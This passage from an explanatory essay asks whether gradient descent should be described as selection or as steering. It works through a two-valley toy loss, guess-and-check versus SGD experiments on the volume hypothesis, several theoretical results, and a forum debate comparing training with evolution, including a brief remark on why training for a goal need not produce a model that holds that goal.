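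*A general account of selection* (Hull, Langman and Glenn, 2001) starts from three processes often called selection: the evolution of genes, the immune system's reaction to antigens, and operant learning, in which behaviour changes according to its consequences. Operant learning resembles the example with two features because it changes the behaviour of one individual and requires no population of individuals. But it does involve a range of behaviours that actually occur and have consequences. David Hull had earlier argued that natural selection requires both reproduction and entities that interact with their environment in a way that affects their share of later generations. The nearby models in a gradient step don't interact with an environment in this way.

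### Where the sharp lines are

A procedure counts as selection if it scores separate options and favours some of them. This test gives a yes-or-no answer once we specify whether the options are models, directions or features. If the options are whole models, hill climbing and evolution strategies are selection, however small their perturbations, and gradient descent is steering. Requiring that variants exist before the environment acts on them gives the same result, except for options that exist only in a program's calculations, such as chess moves.

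Blindness has one sharp boundary, between no advance information and some. Beyond that, it is a matter of degree. In the table of shifted mutations, selection's share of the progress shrinks smoothly as the information improves. Feedback also varies by degree, from a minibatch of four images to the entire data set, but this variation does not correspond to the difference between selection and steering.

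The two tests that put gradient descent on the selection side do so because of how engineers use it. Earlier choices don't affect later options because the training data stay fixed, and only the final output counts because nobody uses the network until training ends. Engineers can change both conditions without changing the update rule. Demski firmly classes gradient descent as selection, but that classification reflects the problem engineers give it, which is to search offline for one good network. People who see steering in it are describing how it gets from one network to the next.

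## Are selection and steering rival claims or two descriptions of one process?

Someone who says that gradient descent selects could mean any of three things:

- Each gradient step selects among the variants around the current model (the step claim).
- Engineers could train networks by real mutation and selection instead, with much the same results (the replacement claim).
- A whole training run picks a low-loss model out of all the possible ones, and the route makes no difference to which one it picks (the endpoint claim).

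The step claim doesn't conflict with steering, because both describe the same move. The replacement claim is a prediction that experiments can test, and it holds only within limits. The endpoint claim conflicts with steering if steering implies that the final model depends on the route training took (path dependence).

### The step claim at Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level gives the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register, one of Marr's examples, solves the problem of adding prices. It may add the digits from right to left and carry, and it may perform those steps with gears or transistors.

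At the computational level, a gradient step solves the problem of finding the change that minimises predicted loss plus a penalty for distance. At the algorithmic level, backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for each parameter, and the program subtracts a small multiple of that slope from the parameter. "It selects the best nearby variant" describes the problem, and "it steers by the slopes" describes how the program solves it. Both descriptions fit any record of the parameters and losses equally well, and someone who already knows the update rule can't predict anything more about the run by calling it selection.

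The description can still be useful because it draws attention to the choice of how to measure distance. Sign descent and natural gradient descent measure it differently.

People can also disagree about the algorithm, for example about whether gradient descent builds and tests neighbouring models. Anyone who reads the program can see that backpropagation does neither. Mutate-and-select procedures do both, but they match the gradient step only on average and only when mutations are tiny.

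### Where replacement works and where it fails

The limit theorems support the replacement claim for tiny mutations, and the experiments with evolution strategies show that selection can train real networks. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) added tests of two local methods that use no gradients. Pattern search changes one parameter at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes to the best network found so far. The conference slides show both methods on image recognition with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training examples. Chiang and colleagues describe the methods' accuracy on new images as similar to that of SGD. The replacement claim predicts this if accuracy is the result that matters, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the methods found similar parameters.

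An example with one parameter shows where replacement fails. The loss L = (x² − 1)² + 0.2x has a valley with its lowest point at x = 0.97, where the loss is 0.20, and a deeper one at x = −1.02, where the loss is −0.20. A hump at x = 0.05, where the loss is about 1, separates them. The model starts at x = 0.5, on the shallower valley's side of the hump, with a loss of 0.66. The slope there is −1.3, so a gradient step with η = 0.1 moves the model to 0.63, and within ten steps it reaches 0.97.

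| Procedure | Start | End | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Mutation, worse mutants never kept, σ = 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Mutation, worse mutants never kept, σ = 1 | 0.5 | −1.02 | −0.20 |
| Best of 1,000 random draws between −2 and 2 | None | −1.02 | −0.20 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.02 | −0.20 |

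With σ = 0.05, mutation and selection end where gradient descent does. To reach the other valley from 0.5, the model would need a single mutation that carried it to about −0.38, because every position in between has a higher loss. That distance is more than 17 times σ, and the chance of such a mutation is less than one in 10^60 per trial. With σ = 1, about 4% of mutations from the bottom of the shallower valley land at a lower loss in the deeper one, so the model crosses after about 25 trials on average. It can't return, because every point in the shallower valley has a higher loss than the bottom of the deeper one.

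The last two rows show that gradient descent can cross the hump too. At x = 1.6 the slope is about 10, so a step with η = 0.2 carries the model over the hump to −0.44, and later steps settle at −1.02. With η = 0.01 it slides down to 0.97 instead. Both methods can therefore end on either side. The outcome depends on whether a single move can reach past the hump, and we can't tell that from whether a method is called "selection".

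### A typical low-loss model

The weakest form of the endpoint claim is that successful training produces a model with a low loss, which is true by definition. The stronger form is that we should expect a typical low-loss model, as if somebody had drawn it at random from all the models that do equally well.

Suppose any loss below 0.3 counts as low in the two-valley example. Guess-and-check draws x at random between −2 and 2 until the loss is low. The acceptable values of x run from −1.32 to −0.59 in the deeper valley and from 0.79 to 1.13 in the shallower one. The first range is about twice as wide, so guess-and-check ends in the deeper valley 68% of the time. Gradient descent with small steps, started from the same random draws, also finds a low-loss model, but it ends in the deeper valley only 51% of the time, because where it ends depends on which side of the hump it starts on.

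In a network with thousands of parameters, the width of a valley becomes a volume in parameter space. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain why networks generalize, or do well on data they weren't trained on. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of these fail on new data. Chiang and colleagues found settings of their network that classified every training image correctly but got 10,000 test images wrong. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that generalize well take up far more space than the others, so almost any method of fitting the data will find one. If this is right, the choice of method has little effect on how well the network performs.

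### Training networks by guess-and-check

Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a version of LeNet, a small image-recognition network, that had more than 10,000 parameters. The network had to tell apart two kinds of image from either MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They drew every parameter at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network classified all the training images correctly, and drew again if it did not. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images.

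These sets had to be tiny. If the network's answers were coin flips, it would get all 32 images right about once in 4.3 billion draws. With 600 images and ten classes, random guessing would get them all right once in 10^600 draws.

The randomly drawn networks were about as accurate on new images as SGD-trained networks with similar losses. Raw losses would make this comparison misleading, because multiplying all the weights of a network that already classifies everything correctly can make its loss as low as one likes without changing its answers. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalized the weights before computing the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by loss. They acknowledge in their slides that without the bins SGD "would perform much much better", because most of the randomly drawn networks had higher losses.

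Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and traced the similarity to SGD's starting parameters, which Chiang and colleagues had also drawn between −1 and 1. Weights this large make the network's outputs large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as every training image is classified correctly. The gradient then almost vanishes, and SGD stops improving while some images are still close to the boundary between the classes.

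Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights in the original range, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy didn't change, because in this kind of network the scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect which class scores highest.

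All of these networks fit their training images perfectly, but SGD still showed path dependence, since its results differed by almost 13 percentage points depending on the scale of the starting weights. A defender of the endpoint claim could object that the networks were not equally good fits, because the better ones also had lower normalized losses. Peleg and Hein checked this by stopping SGD after a single pass through the data, when its normalized losses were similar to those of guess-and-check. Within the same loss bin, SGD's networks were still more accurate on new images than those found by guess-and-check.

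Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training improved nearly all of them on new images. SGD keeps changing a network after the network stops making training errors, because the loss still has a slope. They concluded that the networks SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

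Wider networks generalized better with SGD but not with guess-and-check, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse with guess-and-check and the same or worse with SGD, so the effect of depth seems to come from the architecture. Even in these experiments, then, the endpoint claim is partly right, because part of what determines generalization doesn't depend on how one finds the parameters.

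### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the studies for and against the hypothesis used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images. A 2026 study by Yang and others used larger data sets and estimated volumes with methods from physics. It found that typical low-loss models often did as well as or better than those from SGD.

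To cover the range in between, Pakman and colleagues used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. There are finitely many such networks, but far too many to check one by one. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and records the training and test accuracy of every network it visits. Each visit to a combination of accuracies adds a penalty that makes the walk less likely to accept a move there. Eventually the walk visits all combinations about equally often, and the size of each combination's penalty shows how common it is. This gives the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the training data, without relying on random sampling to find one. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

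The table shows their results for the basic network, which has 75,958 weights. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Data | Training images | Typical random network (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap in points | Random network's errors per gradient-descent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
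| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow. Between 30 and 300 images, the accuracy gap in percentage points shrank in all twelve comparisons (three networks on two data sets, each trained with full gradient descent and with SGD). Between 300 and 600 it grew in four of them. Both methods also got closer to 100% accuracy with more data, which left less room for a gap. On MNIST, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the one trained by gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three networks on the clothing images.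 The evidence that the two methods converge is therefore weaker than the shrinking gaps make it look, and gradient descent was still ahead in every comparison at 600 images.

The distribution of test accuracies also narrowed as the training set grew. With little data, networks that fit it perfectly vary a lot in their accuracy on new images, so the choice among them matters more. With more data, a randomly drawn network is likely to have close to the typical accuracy. The endpoint claim would then be a better approximation for large data sets, if the typical accuracy also rose to match that of gradient descent.

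Full gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the advantage over random networks did not come from minibatch noise. However, the gradient isn't directly usable when weights can only be −1 or 1, so Pakman and colleagues used an adapted method with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. They also caution that binary networks of moderate size differ from the ones engineers normally train.

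### What the proofs say

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that for one class of models the answer depends on the model's shape. The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, given that its rows follow a simple pattern. For example, if each row of a two-by-two table is a multiple of the other, and the first row is 1, 2 and the second starts with 2, the missing entry must be 4. The model represents the table as a product of several matrices, which acts like a network with one layer per matrix.

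As the layers get wider, the table that guess-and-check produces becomes no better outside the measurements than one drawn without looking at the data. In a very wide model with random weights, each entry is a sum of many small independent contributions, and the entries become nearly independent. Fitting the three known entries then gives no information about the fourth. Earlier proofs had shown that gradient descent from small starting weights generalizes well on such problems, under suitable conditions on the measurements. Alexander and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof of a case where guess-and-check is worse than gradient descent.

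Depth has the opposite effect. If the model has no nonlinear steps and its overall scale is held fixed, guess-and-check improves as layers are added and, in the limit, recovers the table perfectly. How the model was found then doesn't affect how well it generalizes.

The newest result in favour of the endpoint claim, from *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), concerns more realistic networks. The learner in this paper picks parameters uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose a network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep could explain the data, but the learner uses one 100 units wide and 10 layers deep. The large network can contain a copy of the small one, with the 90 spare units in each layer switched off. The connections that start at a switched-off unit can then have any weight without affecting the output, and they make up nine tenths of the weights between inner layers.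 Each good small network therefore corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones that behave almost identically. With enough data, this volume exceeds that of the networks that fit the training examples by accident.

If the small network has width w and depth d, the large one has width W and depth D, and there are n examples, the error rate on new data is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In the example this is 30,000/n, so the guarantee is useful only with well over 30,000 examples. Madhow and Wang also extend the result to data with some wrong labels. They call the learning rule unrealistic and study it to learn how much generalization comes from the architecture alone. The theorem limits only this learner's error rate, and gradient descent's could still be lower.

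Nobody can train a language model by guess-and-check, which means drawing random weights until a set performs well. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a very small language model by current standards. The chance of drawing any equally good model could be much higher, but it would have to be higher by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude to make the experiment feasible. At this scale, the evidence has to come from estimates and theory.

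### Does a good model have to be reachable?

The same issue came up in a forum discussion about reinforcement learning. One participant argued that a model pursuing an internal goal closely matched to the reward would score well, so training would obviously favour it. Another replied that this depends on which models are nearby in parameter space. If everything around the high-scoring model scores badly, training may be unable to reach it. The second participant accepted a comparison with evolution, which also works through small variations, but warned against "only thinking about the selection part", as if gradient descent simply picked a low-loss model from the space of possible ones.

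The two-valley example supports the warning. A model at −1.02 has the lowest loss, but small steps from 0.5 never reach it. To predict that training will produce a certain kind of model, one needs more evidence besides showing that it would score well. One needs either a reason to think that training can reach it, or evidence that models of this kind fill most of the low-loss volume and that volume predicts the result.

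A third participant suggested that the reachable space can only narrow during training, just as fish could evolve into humans or orcas but orcas could not evolve into humans. Others disagreed, pointing out that environments change and that the same trait often evolves more than once. Each side is right about some procedures. If a procedure makes tiny mutations and never accepts one that raises the loss, a model that starts at 0.5 can only reach positions between 0.5 and 1.28, and this range shrinks as the loss falls. A procedure that sometimes accepts worse mutants can leave that range, and minibatch noise can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning, the data also change as the model's behaviour changes, so positions that were unreachable may become reachable.

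### Selection as a starting point for predictions

The defender of the forum proof on natural selection thinks the comparison is still worth making because it gives a reasonable prior to use until more specific evidence is available. Its main lesson is that selecting things for achieving a result doesn't necessarily produce things that want that result. In AI safety, this is a reason not to assume that a network trained to reach a goal has adopted that goal.

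This lesson holds without the endpoint claim, because training responds to the loss and not to the reasons the loss is low. If two networks give the same outputs on the training data for different reasons, they have the same loss, whether one describes training as selection or as steering. The slopes may still move their parameters in different directions, but those directions depend on how changing the parameters would change the outputs.

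Another participant listed further parallels. Networks can fit their training data too closely, much as species can adapt so closely to one niche that they do badly elsewhere. A network that learns a second task may lose its ability at the first, just as a species in a new environment may lose structures it no longer uses. Training a network to resist attacks tends to lower its performance on ordinary inputs, and similarly, bacteria that resist antibiotics tend to lose out to other bacteria when there are no antibiotics.

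A critic objected that people had found these parallels only after the facts were known, and that even a little knowledge of deep learning allows better predictions. For example, engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, and the critic saw no equivalent in evolution. The participant answered that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so a clever person might have predicted the lowering of the learning rate, though nobody had.

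The critic also argued that the two processes favour different kinds of solution. A mutation can set off a very long chain of chemical steps if the organism has enough energy, while a network has to produce its output in a limited number of layers. A network may therefore be unable to implement a solution that is simple in evolution. This objection is about the network's architecture, so it would apply equally if engineers trained the same network by real mutation and selection.
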